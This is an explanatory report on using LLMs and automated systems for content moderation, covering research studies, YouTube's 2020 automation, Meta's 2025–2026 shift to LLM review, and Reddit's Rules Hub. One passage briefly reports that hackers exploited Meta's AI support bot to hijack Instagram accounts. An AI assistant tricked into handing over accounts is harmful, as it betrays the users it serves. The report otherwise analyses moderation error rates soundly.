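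These methods are meant to find likely mistakes, but a platform may also want people to decide posts on which reasonable people disagree. Yadav found that the decision model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying such comments. Measuring the model's uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, worked much better, with an AUC of 0.75. But choosing comments for review this way hardly reduced the penalty from mistakes compared with choosing at random. Under the penalties Yadav used, removing a comment that splits raters evenly incurs 0.5 on average, the same as a review. The method also failed on a separate hate-speech dataset, where its AUC was 0.52.

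### Deciding in advance what the model may handle

People can also define the kinds of post on which they trust the model, instead of checking individual decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 crowd workers, who searched comments and wrote keyword rules. The system acted on a comment only if it contained a keyword and the model classified it as toxic. A rule for the word "you", for example, let the model separate personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

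On Wikipedia comments, which were similar to the model's training data, this combination was more precise than either the model or keyword rules alone. On Reddit comments, which were unlike the training data, it beat the model but not the keyword rules. Even when the model acted only on scores above 0.93, its precision on Reddit comments was only 58 per cent. Lai and colleagues also tried a version of the combination in a Reddit community, where the moderators asked them to switch it off because of the false alarms.

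Conformal prediction offers a statistical guarantee instead of a person's judgement about where the model works. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) applies it to toxic comments. The platform runs its model on a set of labelled posts and records the probability the model gave to each correct label. If that probability was at least 0.3 for 90 per cent of the posts, then for a new post the system keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A post with a 90 per cent chance of being toxic keeps only the toxic label, and the platform can act on it. A post with a 60 per cent chance keeps both the toxic and non-toxic labels, so it goes to a person.

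The guarantee is that the correct label will be among those kept at least 90 per cent of the time, on average, provided that new posts resemble the labelled ones. But if a fifth of posts get both labels, those can't be wrong, so all the mistakes fall on the other four-fifths, where the error rate could be 12.5 per cent. Because the guarantee is an average, it can also hold when the method often fails on rare violations, just as accuracy can be high despite such failures. A platform would need separate guarantees for violations and acceptable posts, and enough labelled examples of each.

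### People and models on the same 1,500 videos

Zefr also compared models with professional reviewers on brand safety, the task of keeping advertisements away from content advertisers want to avoid. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 videos in a dozen languages from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers and models checked no more than the first minute of each video for three kinds of content: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

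| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human reviewers | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 85% | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 87% | 86% | 0.86 | $459 |

People were clearly more accurate, but they cost about 65 cents per video, compared with 2 cents for Flash-Lite. The comparison probably favours people somewhat, because the reference labels came from Zefr's own reviewers, and a senior colleague measured those reviewers' accuracy by checking a sample of their work. The models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

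Gemini 2.0 Flash found about as many of the risky videos as people did, so it could serve as a first filter. It would flag roughly 960 of the 1,500 videos. If people checked only those, the total cost would fall by 30 per cent, to about $680. More than half of the 1,500 videos were risky, so the saving would be much larger on ordinary content.

Checking several models' labels against each other would not have caught every mistake, since all six mislabelled a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Levi and colleagues found that the models generally did worse in languages other than English, which is a reason to measure the automated error rate separately for each language.

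### Reviewers who follow the model

A human check is worth less if the reviewer simply accepts the model's suggestion. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on such suggestions, a tendency called the algorithmic compliance effect.

Suppose the model is wrong on 40 per cent of the posts it sends for review, and a reviewer working alone would be wrong on 10 per cent. If the reviewer accepts the model's answer without thinking half the time, the error rate on these posts rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Simulations that assume a perfect reviewer, like those by Kivlichan and colleagues, leave out this effect of the model's answer on the reviewer.

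The keyword experiment by Lai and colleagues has some direct evidence that a model can mislead the people who work with it. On Reddit, a common swear word was a poor sign of abuse, but it was among the ten most popular rules of participants who could see the model's predictions. It was not in the top ten for those who worked without the model. Participants who also saw a list of the words the model relied on wrote less precise sets of rules than those who saw only its predictions. The participants were crowd workers, however, and experienced moderators might be harder to mislead.

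A model's influence on moderators can be beneficial. Wikipedia's software flags edits whose risk scores exceed certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost equally risky, so any sudden difference in how moderators treat them is probably due to the flag. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) compared such edits and found that flags can lead to fairer treatment of editors who would otherwise attract extra scrutiny, though the effect may depend on the reason for that scrutiny.

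A platform can measure compliance by hiding the model's suggestion from reviewers on a random sample of posts. If reviewers disagree with the model much more often when they can't see its suggestion, some of their usual agreement is probably compliance.

### What it costs to check

To find out how often its automatic removals are wrong, a platform needs people to review a random sample of them. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* removals is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 removals, that chance is about 5 per cent. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. When reviewers find no errors, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 reviews. If they find one error, they need to review about 475 removals instead of 300 to establish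 the 1 per cent bound.

Since errors can be concentrated in one language or group of users, each needs its own sample. A platform with 10 policies and 20 languages has 200 combinations, which would take 60,000 reviews at 300 per combination. Checking five groups of users separately within each combination would take 300,000 reviews. At the 65 cents per video that Zefr's reviewers cost, the total would be $39,000 without the separate groups or $195,000 with them, and the platform would have to repeat the check after any major change to the model or the policy. Some combinations may not have 300 automatic removals to check. Reviewers should see the sampled removals mixed with posts that stayed up, so that they can't guess the model's decision.

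Checking for missed violations is harder. If hateful posts were as rare as in the Twitter sample, a platform that removed nothing would have a 42 per cent chance of finding no hateful posts in a random sample of 300. Wei and colleagues propose sampling separately from high-scoring and low-scoring posts, which would reduce the work.

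## What happened on platforms that automated

YouTube and Meta have let software make many decisions that people used to make. YouTube did so suddenly in 2020, with older classifiers, and published enough figures to show some of the effects. Meta is now replacing human review with LLMs, but it has also changed its rules and cut its staff since the start of 2025, so the effect of the LLMs is hard to isolate.

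### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally looks for videos that may break the rules and sends them to people, who decide whether to remove them. Reviewers clear millions of these videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic sent reviewers home in March 2020, the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, or let the software remove more videos by itself and accept more mistakes.

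YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Tubefilter (2020) reported that total removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, an increase of 87 per cent, although YouTube's own post describes it as more than double. About a third of the removals were for child safety and more than a quarter for spam, according to the counts in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

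The table also includes the number of appeals and reinstatements, taken from a copy of a Verge report, and Google's (2022) figures for a later quarter.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 | 29,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
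| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% | 11% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Removals less than doubled in spring 2020, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. Reinstatements may have risen partly because YouTube had put more staff on appeals and so handled them faster, and some of the videos reinstated in the second quarter may have been appealed before it began. YouTube also stopped counting appeals against age restrictions, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. It made that change in June 2020, before it published the second-quarter figures, so the two 2020 quarters are probably comparable.

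YouTube limited the harm from wrong removals. It normally gives a channel a "strike" when it removes a video, and repeated strikes can lead YouTube to delete the channel. During this period, it gave no strike for a video that nobody had reviewed unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. Other platforms could do the same, since a wrong automatic removal does less damage if it doesn't count against the user.

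By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans" and that people were especially needed for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. The lower reinstatement rate in 2022 fits that explanation, but YouTube also had two more years to improve its classifiers.

The errors increased mainly because YouTube removed more videos without a human check. YouTube was not using LLMs for moderation in 2020, so none of this is evidence about LLMs. YouTube's post also mentions a slower effect. Reviewers' decisions train the classifiers, so a platform that stops human review also stops producing the labels that keep them up to date. A platform that replaces reviewers with an LLM has the same problem if it trains the LLM on the reviewers' decisions.

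### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

YouTube reinstated about half of the videos whose owners appealed in spring 2020, but fewer than 3 per cent of removals led to an appeal. If all the removals that weren't appealed were correct, 1.4 per cent of removals were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure was 49 per cent, or about 5.6 million videos. The appeals data aren't enough to determine where the true figure lay between these two estimates.

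The share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly removed users who appeal, and *v* the share of rightly removed users who appeal. If the people deciding the appeals are always right, then:

overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*v*)

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of those removals are wrong. If 10 per cent of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and 2 per cent of the others do, 10 of the 28 appeals will succeed, an overturn rate of 36 per cent. If 10 per cent of both groups appeal, 10 of the 100 appeals will succeed, so the overturn rate will be 10 per cent even though the error rate is the same.

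Platforms find fewer of their mistakes when something discourages users from appealing. In spring 2020, a YouTuber who lost a video but received no strike had less reason to appeal, so the appeals from that period may understate how many removals were wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes when they decide appeals. If a platform used the same LLM to remove a post and to decide the appeal, the model would often repeat its error, and the overturn rate would fall without any improvement in accuracy.

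Missed violations never appear in these appeal statistics, because the platform took no action that anybody could overturn. A platform can therefore improve its appeal figures by removing less. YouTube estimates missed violations with its "violative view rate", the share of views going to videos that break its rules. In the third quarter of 2022, the rate was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000.

### Fewer mistakes at Meta in 2025

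In January 2025 Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its rules on subjects such as gender and immigration, as SMEX, a digital-rights group for West Asia and North Africa, reports. At the same time, it narrowed its automated searches to illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and began using LLMs for second opinions on some content.

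US enforcement mistakes then fell by half, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75 per cent. Prevalence, Meta's measure of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, stayed about the same in most areas during the first quarter.

But Meta's removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, also fell by as much as 50 per cent, according to eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). A platform that goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 mistakes has halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate. The later 75 per cent fall in mistakes is better evidence of improvement, because removals would also have had to fall by 75 per cent to explain it.

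Social Media Today raised the same objection to the second-quarter figures. Meta was taking much less action against bullying and finding less of it before users reported it, which would let more bullying through.

Because Meta had changed its rules, prevalence could stay steady even if users saw more of what the old rules prohibited. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. To compare the two periods fairly, Meta would have to judge a sample of posts from each under the same rules.

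Because so many things changed at once, nobody outside Meta can tell how much the LLM second opinions contributed. In May 2025 the company wrote that LLMs were beginning to exceed human performance in "select policy areas" (quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*), a much narrower claim than the one it made a year later.

Meta first published a worldwide error rate for the third quarter of 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram. Even this very low rate could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items.

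The figure also looks much worse as a share of removals. Social Media Today quotes Meta's precision as more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so as many as one in eight Instagram removals may have been wrong. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's rate of mistakes held steady in the next quarter, except that the number of false positives more than doubled.

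### Replacing reviewers with LLMs in 2026

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the more advanced systems Meta announced in March 2026 are built on LLMs. Meta said that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In a broader test, one system reduced views of ads containing scams and other serious violations by 7 per cent. This effect is smaller but closer to what users experience.

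Meta promised to deploy the systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. It said it would rely less on outside contractors, but people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta did not say in the announcement who would decide ordinary appeals against removed posts.

It also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. A system can process a language without moderating it well, as the audit of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments found with earlier models.

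The company said its rules would stay the same. That makes the 2026 results easier to interpret than those from 2025, because changes are less likely to come from new rules.

On 25 June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced half of all requests for human review and would handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's summary, *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

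These are shares of the cases that used to go to people, and older software already decided many others. Suppose that software decides 990,000 of a million cases and people decide the other 10,000. If an LLM takes over 9,000 of the cases that people decided, the automated share rises only from 99 to 99.9 per cent, even though the platform had previously thought those 9,000 needed a person.

Some employees thought Meta was moving too fast. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that they told the Financial Times the models were removing or hiding harmless posts and the company had too few ways to measure performance. Meta rejected the criticism about measurement and denied that it was automating to save money, although the newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars.

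At the same time, Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of Gemini is weak evidence of how Muse Spark will perform, so Meta would have to repeat its comparisons with reviewers after the switch.

In August, Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) described Project OT, a plan to hand much of Meta's work to AI agents. Executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent. Meta laid off about 10 per cent of its employees in May but called off a second round of layoffs planned for November. According to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, the company replied that the 60 per cent figure came from scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut the whole workforce by that much.

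The investigation is mostly about engineers. Changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220 per cent in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by only 36 per cent. Serious technical and security incidents rose by 40 per cent. These figures do not measure whether an LLM can recognise a threat, but they are a reason to be careful with claims about productivity.

An incident closer to moderation happened in June, when hackers exploited Meta's AI support bot to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House page. In March, Meta had introduced an AI support assistant, apparently the same product, to tell users why a post had been removed and how to appeal. An assistant that can be tricked into giving an account to the wrong person is not yet a safe substitute for the staff who used to help people recover their accounts.

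### What Meta's staff described in November

The Guardian interviewed Meta employees for a report published on 25 November, which Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. In the quoted passage, one employee described moderation by "skeleton teams", and some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said that the automated systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts.

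One Meta employee said that after a moderation mistake, it had become much harder for users to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case, even if they knew someone at the company (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Another employee said they had tried to contact certain teams and found that those teams no longer existed.

Slow corrections result from the staff cuts and would remain even if the LLMs were excellent. Suppose a company replaces reviewers who wrongly removed 100 posts a day with an LLM that wrongly removes the same number. If the company used to correct half of these errors within a day and now takes a month, users are worse off even though the error rate is the same. For a post about an election or a protest, a correction a month later may be useless.

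Interviews with employees are good evidence of what kinds of failure occur, but they don't reliably show how common those failures are. People who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong, and staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to doubt what would replace them. Employees may still know about failures that are not visible in Meta's averages.

The one outside count comes from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, so some of the increase may be due to more people knowing where to report them. The totals also don't separate bans by LLMs from bans by people or older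 software.

According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in 12 was wrong. Precision was about the same as in late 2025 on Facebook and perhaps somewhat better on Instagram, even though LLMs had replaced about half of human review requests by the end of June. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of everything it acts on, whether a system or a reviewer made the decision. The combined figures therefore can't be used to tell whether the LLMs are better or worse than the people they replaced, and a worldwide average could hide a serious decline in one country.

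In the same report, Meta credits LLMs with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook. The prevalence of such content fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. This is the most specific public result that Meta attributes to LLMs. However, Meta had announced that its next reports would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model misses the same images as the enforcing model, prevalence will appear lower than it is. People could check how much of the fall is real by labelling samples from both quarters.

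### Checking the 13 per cent claim

In response to the Guardian, Meta said tests showed that, on average, its newer systems make "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" when enforcing the rules and find 10 per cent more real violations. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, so the tests may predate the full switch to Muse Spark.

If the claim is right, the improvement is useful but modest. If reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violations and wrongly removed 100 acceptable posts, the LLM would find 770 and wrongly remove 87, which would raise precision from 87.5 to about 90 per cent. It would still miss 230 violations. Both figures are relative, so the claim could be true whether the reviewers are almost always right or often wrong.

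The languages in the test matter a great deal. In this invented example, the LLM makes exactly 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall:

| | Share of the test | Reviewers' error rate | LLM's error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Other languages | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

Outside English, the LLM makes 50% more mistakes than the reviewers. Meta's average and its employees' complaints could therefore both be accurate, but checking this would require separate results for each language.

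A test would need about 7,900 decisions by reviewers and 7,900 by the LLM in each language to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 10 to 8.7 per cent. Fewer would be enough if both judged the same posts, which would also make the comparison fairer. If the LLM judged mostly obvious spam while the reviewers judged mostly satire and threats that might be jokes, the LLM could make fewer mistakes without being the better moderator.

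The sample should come from the cases that the LLM will take over. If software had already flagged all of those cases, the test couldn't support a claim about finding more violations, because it would leave out everything the software had missed. TikTok's test of its cascade had the same limitation.

Another problem is who decides what counts as a mistake. According to heise online, Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' decisions in past appeals. Testing the models against the same kind of decisions would favour them, as it may have done on Reddit. Labels from another LLM could repeat the models' errors. The best reference would be decisions by specialists who speak the language and don't know whether a person or a model made the original decision.

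Meta would also have to say which reviewers it tested, because contractors working quickly through a long queue are easier to beat than experienced moderators like those who did better than GPT-4 in 2023.

Meta could measure the LLM's effect on errors with a standard experiment. It could send a random share of one review queue to the LLM and the rest to people, during the same weeks and under the same rules, and have specialists check a sample from each. Because the assignment would be random, a difference in errors would be due to the LLM and not to new rules or a different mix of posts. To measure the effect of the staff cuts, the company could compare how quickly it corrects mistakes in teams that shrank and in teams that didn't.

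### Account bans and the Oversight Board

Wrongly banning a user does more damage than wrongly removing a post, because the user can lose years of posts, contacts and sometimes a business. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta created to review its decisions, has taken up its first case on bans, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The case concerns an account that Meta permanently disabled for targeting public figures.

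SMEX complained in its submission that the Board had not said whether people or automated systems first reviewed the posts. The Board had also not described the posts' content or named the country. Without knowing whether a person or an automated system made the decision, nobody can use the case as evidence for or against automation, whatever the Board concludes about the ban.

In 2025, 74 per cent of requests to the group's helpdesk concerned moderation or suspensions. Instagram accounted for more than 53 per cent of all reports and Facebook for 22 per cent. People contact a helpdesk because something has gone wrong, so these figures don't measure how often Meta bans the wrong account.

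Several suspended users told the helpdesk that they could not open Instagram's "Account status" page, which lists the posts that Meta has flagged or removed. They could not find out what they had supposedly done, so they could not challenge it. Meta's help page says that users "may be able" to request a review within a certain time, and that the company can't restore accounts it disabled for severe violations. Wrong bans that users cannot challenge would never be counted as successful appeals.

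Two of SMEX's examples show Meta enforcing its rules both too strictly and too loosely. Meta temporarily suspended an LGBTQ activist for sharing an image of a veiled woman without a bra, which SMEX considers artistic expression. In Syria, it repeatedly suspended women and activists who reported violence against minorities, while accounts that incited the violence stayed up. Changing the threshold would not reduce both kinds of error, so Meta would need models or reviewers that are better at judging posts about the local conflict.

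SMEX wants every user to be entitled to at least one human review, however serious the alleged violation. That would require far fewer human reviews than having people check every automatic removal. On YouTube in 2020, users appealed less than 3 per cent of removals, although more would probably appeal if they knew a person would read their appeal.

### Reddit lets moderators choose

Reddit has introduced LLM moderation more gradually. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) describes the site's Rules Hub, which uses an LLM to check whether a post or comment violates the intent of a community's written rules. Volunteer moderators still write the rules. For each rule, they can choose whether the system sends a suspected violation to their review queue, filters it, or removes it automatically.

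An LLM's false positives do more harm if it removes posts than if it only flags them for moderators. Suppose a community receives 1,000 posts a week, 50 of which break a rule, and the LLM has a recall of 80 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent. It will pick out 40 violations and 38 acceptable posts. If it only flags them, the moderators read all 78 and keep the 38 acceptable ones. If it removes them, it takes down 38 acceptable posts a week, and the moderators find out only if somebody complains or they read the log.

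Moderators can try a rule on older posts before they switch it on, and the log records why the system acted. Few platforms give the people affected by automation this much chance to test it. Moderators could sensibly start by having the tool flag posts, record how often they agree with it, and allow automatic removal only for rules where they nearly always do. That might take less than a week for "no links to shops" and might never happen for "argue in good faith".

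Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities and made it available to new ones in August 2026, with a wider release planned for later in the year. The company says it isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. That caution fits the results of Zhan and colleagues, whose prompted models missed most of what moderators removed from communities with demanding local standards, such as r/askscience. But new communities are the least able to check the tool in advance, because they have few old posts on which to test a rule.

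Reddit has not published error rates comparable to Meta's precision figures. A site-wide average would be of little use to moderators anyway, because they decide separately for each rule.

### TikTok and the meaning of "automated"

TikTok has also cut moderation staff while relying more on AI. In August 2025 it put several hundred jobs in Britain at risk, and said automated systems already removed more than 85 per cent of the content it took down for breaking its rules. It planned to move some of the work to other European offices and outside firms, so the number of jobs lost in Britain doesn't measure how much work software took over.

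Like Facebook's old claim about terrorist content, the 85 per cent covers only what the platform removed, not what it missed. It also can't be compared with the figures from other companies, because each counts something different:

| Platform | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---:|---|
| YouTube, spring 2020 | 95% first found by software | Removed videos |
| TikTok, 2025 | more than 85% removed by automation | Removed content |
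| Meta, June 2026 | about half handled by LLMs | Requests for human review |
| X, 2024 | 0.25% handled automatically | Posts flagged for hate speech |

The 95 per cent figure that Axios reported for YouTube is the share of detection done by software, not the share of decisions. In a normal quarter, people review many of the videos that the software finds.

The EU's public database of moderation decisions is more consistent. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms submit a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. They state whether software detected the post and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person. Meta also includes the number of account restrictions in its EU transparency reports, according to an appendix to its report on the Oversight Board.

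Even so, the database contains only restrictions that platforms imposed, so it can't be used to find violations they missed. It also doesn't record whether an automated decision came from an LLM or an older classifier. It is better suited to following one company over time. If Meta does hand nine in ten reviews of some formats to LLMs by the end of 2026, the fully automated share of its decisions on those formats in the EU should rise. Researchers could then have people who speak the relevant languages check a sample of those posts, if Meta gives them access to what it removed.

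## Surveys, interviews and legal limits on automated decisions

An LLM may be the wrong choice for moderation even if it makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers, because users may reject its decisions, volunteer moderators may lose control of their own rules, and the law sometimes requires human involvement.

In *Content moderation by LLM*, Huang (2025) argues that accuracy is a misleading measure because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases. For an obvious scam, a quick and correct decision is enough. In a hard case, people may disagree about which decision is correct, so the platform also has to show that it decided fairly.

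### What people say about automated moderators

Most evidence on trust comes from experiments that vary who supposedly made a moderation decision. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible*, recruited nearly 400 people to try what they described as a new social network. Over two days, participants saw that a harassing comment, either clearly harsh or ambiguous, had been moderated. The site attributed the moderation to other users or to AI, or named no moderator, making six groups of about 65 people.

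According to Newswise's *Users Question AI's Ability to Moderate Online Harassment*, participants saw less accountability in AI moderation than in moderation by other users, and trusted its decisions less, only when the comment was ambiguous. If so, users might accept a cascade that sends doubtful cases to people.

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) tested how US Facebook users judged decisions attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. According to Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation*, participants considered algorithms the most impartial of the four but less legitimate than expert panels, so users' doubts about algorithms do not seem to come from a perceived lack of impartiality. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. A more accurate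 model should therefore gain some legitimacy, but less on posts where any decision will anger somebody.

Trust in AI moderation also varies with the person and the system's design. In an experiment at Penn State with 676 participants, people trusted AI moderation more when they could give the system feedback and less when they were reminded that machines can't make subjective judgements. Another Penn State study found that people who distrust others trust AI moderators more, while experienced technology users trust them less.

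Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School calls the overall pattern an "LLM trust deficit", although many of the studies behind it did not test LLMs. He presented newer work in a seven-minute talk at the Trust & Safety Research Conference in September 2025. Participants played users whose post had been removed. In some versions an LLM had made the decision, and in others participants could consult LLM-based agents about it.

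Bernard reports that participants again rated LLM moderators below human ones, and that LLMs built trust when they explained a decision and helped users understand the policy. Bernard gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of either effect is unclear. The result fits an earlier review. *Online Content Moderation* (Katsaros, Kim and Tyler, 2023) found no inherent conflict between algorithms and a process that users experience as fair. Wisniak likewise considers LLMs most promising for explanations, triage and appeals, and dangerous as blunt removal tools.

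Participants in the 2022 experiments who read that "AI" had moderated a comment may have imagined a keyword filter, and people who now use chatbots every day might answer differently. Answers to general questions about AI may also be unstable. In interviews for *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), people on decentralised social networks set different limits on generative AI depending on how a network would use it, and the same person's limits changed from one scenario to the next.

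### What people do after a removal

People who say they distrust automated moderation may still respond well to it. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed users after 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They used words such as "bot" in usernames to classify the moderators as bots, named individuals or shared team accounts. They then scored each user's later behaviour from 0 to 1 for self-censorship (an unusually large drop in posting) and for compliance (neither withdrawing nor continuing to break the rules).

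The average compliance score was 0.045 higher after a removal by a bot than after one by a named moderator, and the self-censorship score was 0.072 lower. Self-censorship was highest after removals by shared team accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's decision less personally.

However, the bots handled easier cases. About four-fifths of the bot removals with a known reason concerned formatting or account problems, such as a new account or too little "karma", Reddit's reputation score. For named moderators, the share was about a third. Users who need more karma have a good reason to keep posting. The difference between bots and people was larger for harmful content, but moderators may give bots only the clearest cases there too. Many of these bots probably follow fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence about LLMs.

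Zhou and colleagues also found that longer removal messages were associated with more repeat violations, and that this link was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems. Moderators may write more to people who are already causing trouble. But explanations that raise trust among participants in an experiment may do little to change the worst offenders. Cho and Liu (2025), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse*, similarly found that LLMs taking part in conversations as moderators gave specific and fair feedback on toxic behaviour but struggled to make users more respectful.

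Surveys become more useful when researchers can match the answers to later behaviour. A study of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, described in the course slides *Psychology of Content Moderation*, surveyed 2,536 people who had reported content and 1,004 who had had content removed. The researchers also had platform records for the six months before the survey and the three months after it. They asked how fair people found the moderation but did not compare software with human moderators, which the same design could do.

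In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Are (2025) interviewed people who had tried to recover posts or accounts through automated appeals on Instagram and TikTok. Transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers, and failures in the appeals process created opportunities for fraud and scams. Because Are chose interviewees whom the platforms had removed, the interviews can't show how often appeals fail.

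### What moderators would hand over

Volunteer moderators seem willing to use automation if they keep the final decision. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) cites interviews with 26 moderators of Facebook groups, who cared more about control over the outcome than about the tool's accuracy. Reddit's Rules Hub fits this preference because moderators choose for each rule whether the LLM may remove posts or only flag them.

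Automation may not stop volunteer moderators from leaving. *Altruism as Infrastructure* cites research in which moderators left mainly because of conflict with fellow moderators, rather than with abusive users. An LLM that removes abuse would not resolve those conflicts, and moderators could also disagree over what to put in its instructions.

The strongest argument for automating the work of paid reviewers is that it can harm them. They may spend whole shifts looking at violence and sexual abuse. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Software that recognised the worst material could spare people from seeing much of it.

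Whether automation protects reviewers depends on which posts the software takes over. Suppose five reviewers each check 500 posts a day, 25 of them disturbing. If software takes over 2,000 harmless posts and the company keeps one reviewer for the remaining 500, that person sees all 125 disturbing posts instead of 25. The other four avoid them only because they have lost their jobs. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) predicts a shift of this kind, with less routine moderation and more complex, high-consequence work. A company that wants to protect its reviewers should therefore measure how much disturbing material each person sees, as well as how many reviews it has automated.

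Moderation professionals also want someone to be accountable for mistakes. Those interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that users can accept a decision they disagree with if they think the process is fair. One participant said, "People don't have to all agree with all the decisions."

### Rules that a machine applies

Neumann and colleagues argue that policy-as-prompt removes part of the process by which communities make their rules. When volunteer moderators discuss borderline posts, they come to understand a rule differently and sometimes rewrite it. If an LLM decides those posts, the moderators have less to discuss and lose the expertise that comes from applying the rules. Some moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make it harder to evade, and members would then be unable to read the instructions that govern them.

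Moderators who see only the posts a model flags may not come across new coded language until somebody complains. For example, some users write a juice-box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds similar, according to CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, which the group submitted to Meta's Oversight Board in October 2026. Moderators who read posts every day may notice such a code and add it to the rules.

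*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) makes a legal version of the argument, about the gap between the rules a platform publishes and the way its software decides. It starts with the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because lawmakers have decided in advance what is forbidden. A ban on driving at an "unreasonable" speed is a standard, which leaves the police and courts to weigh the circumstances of each case.

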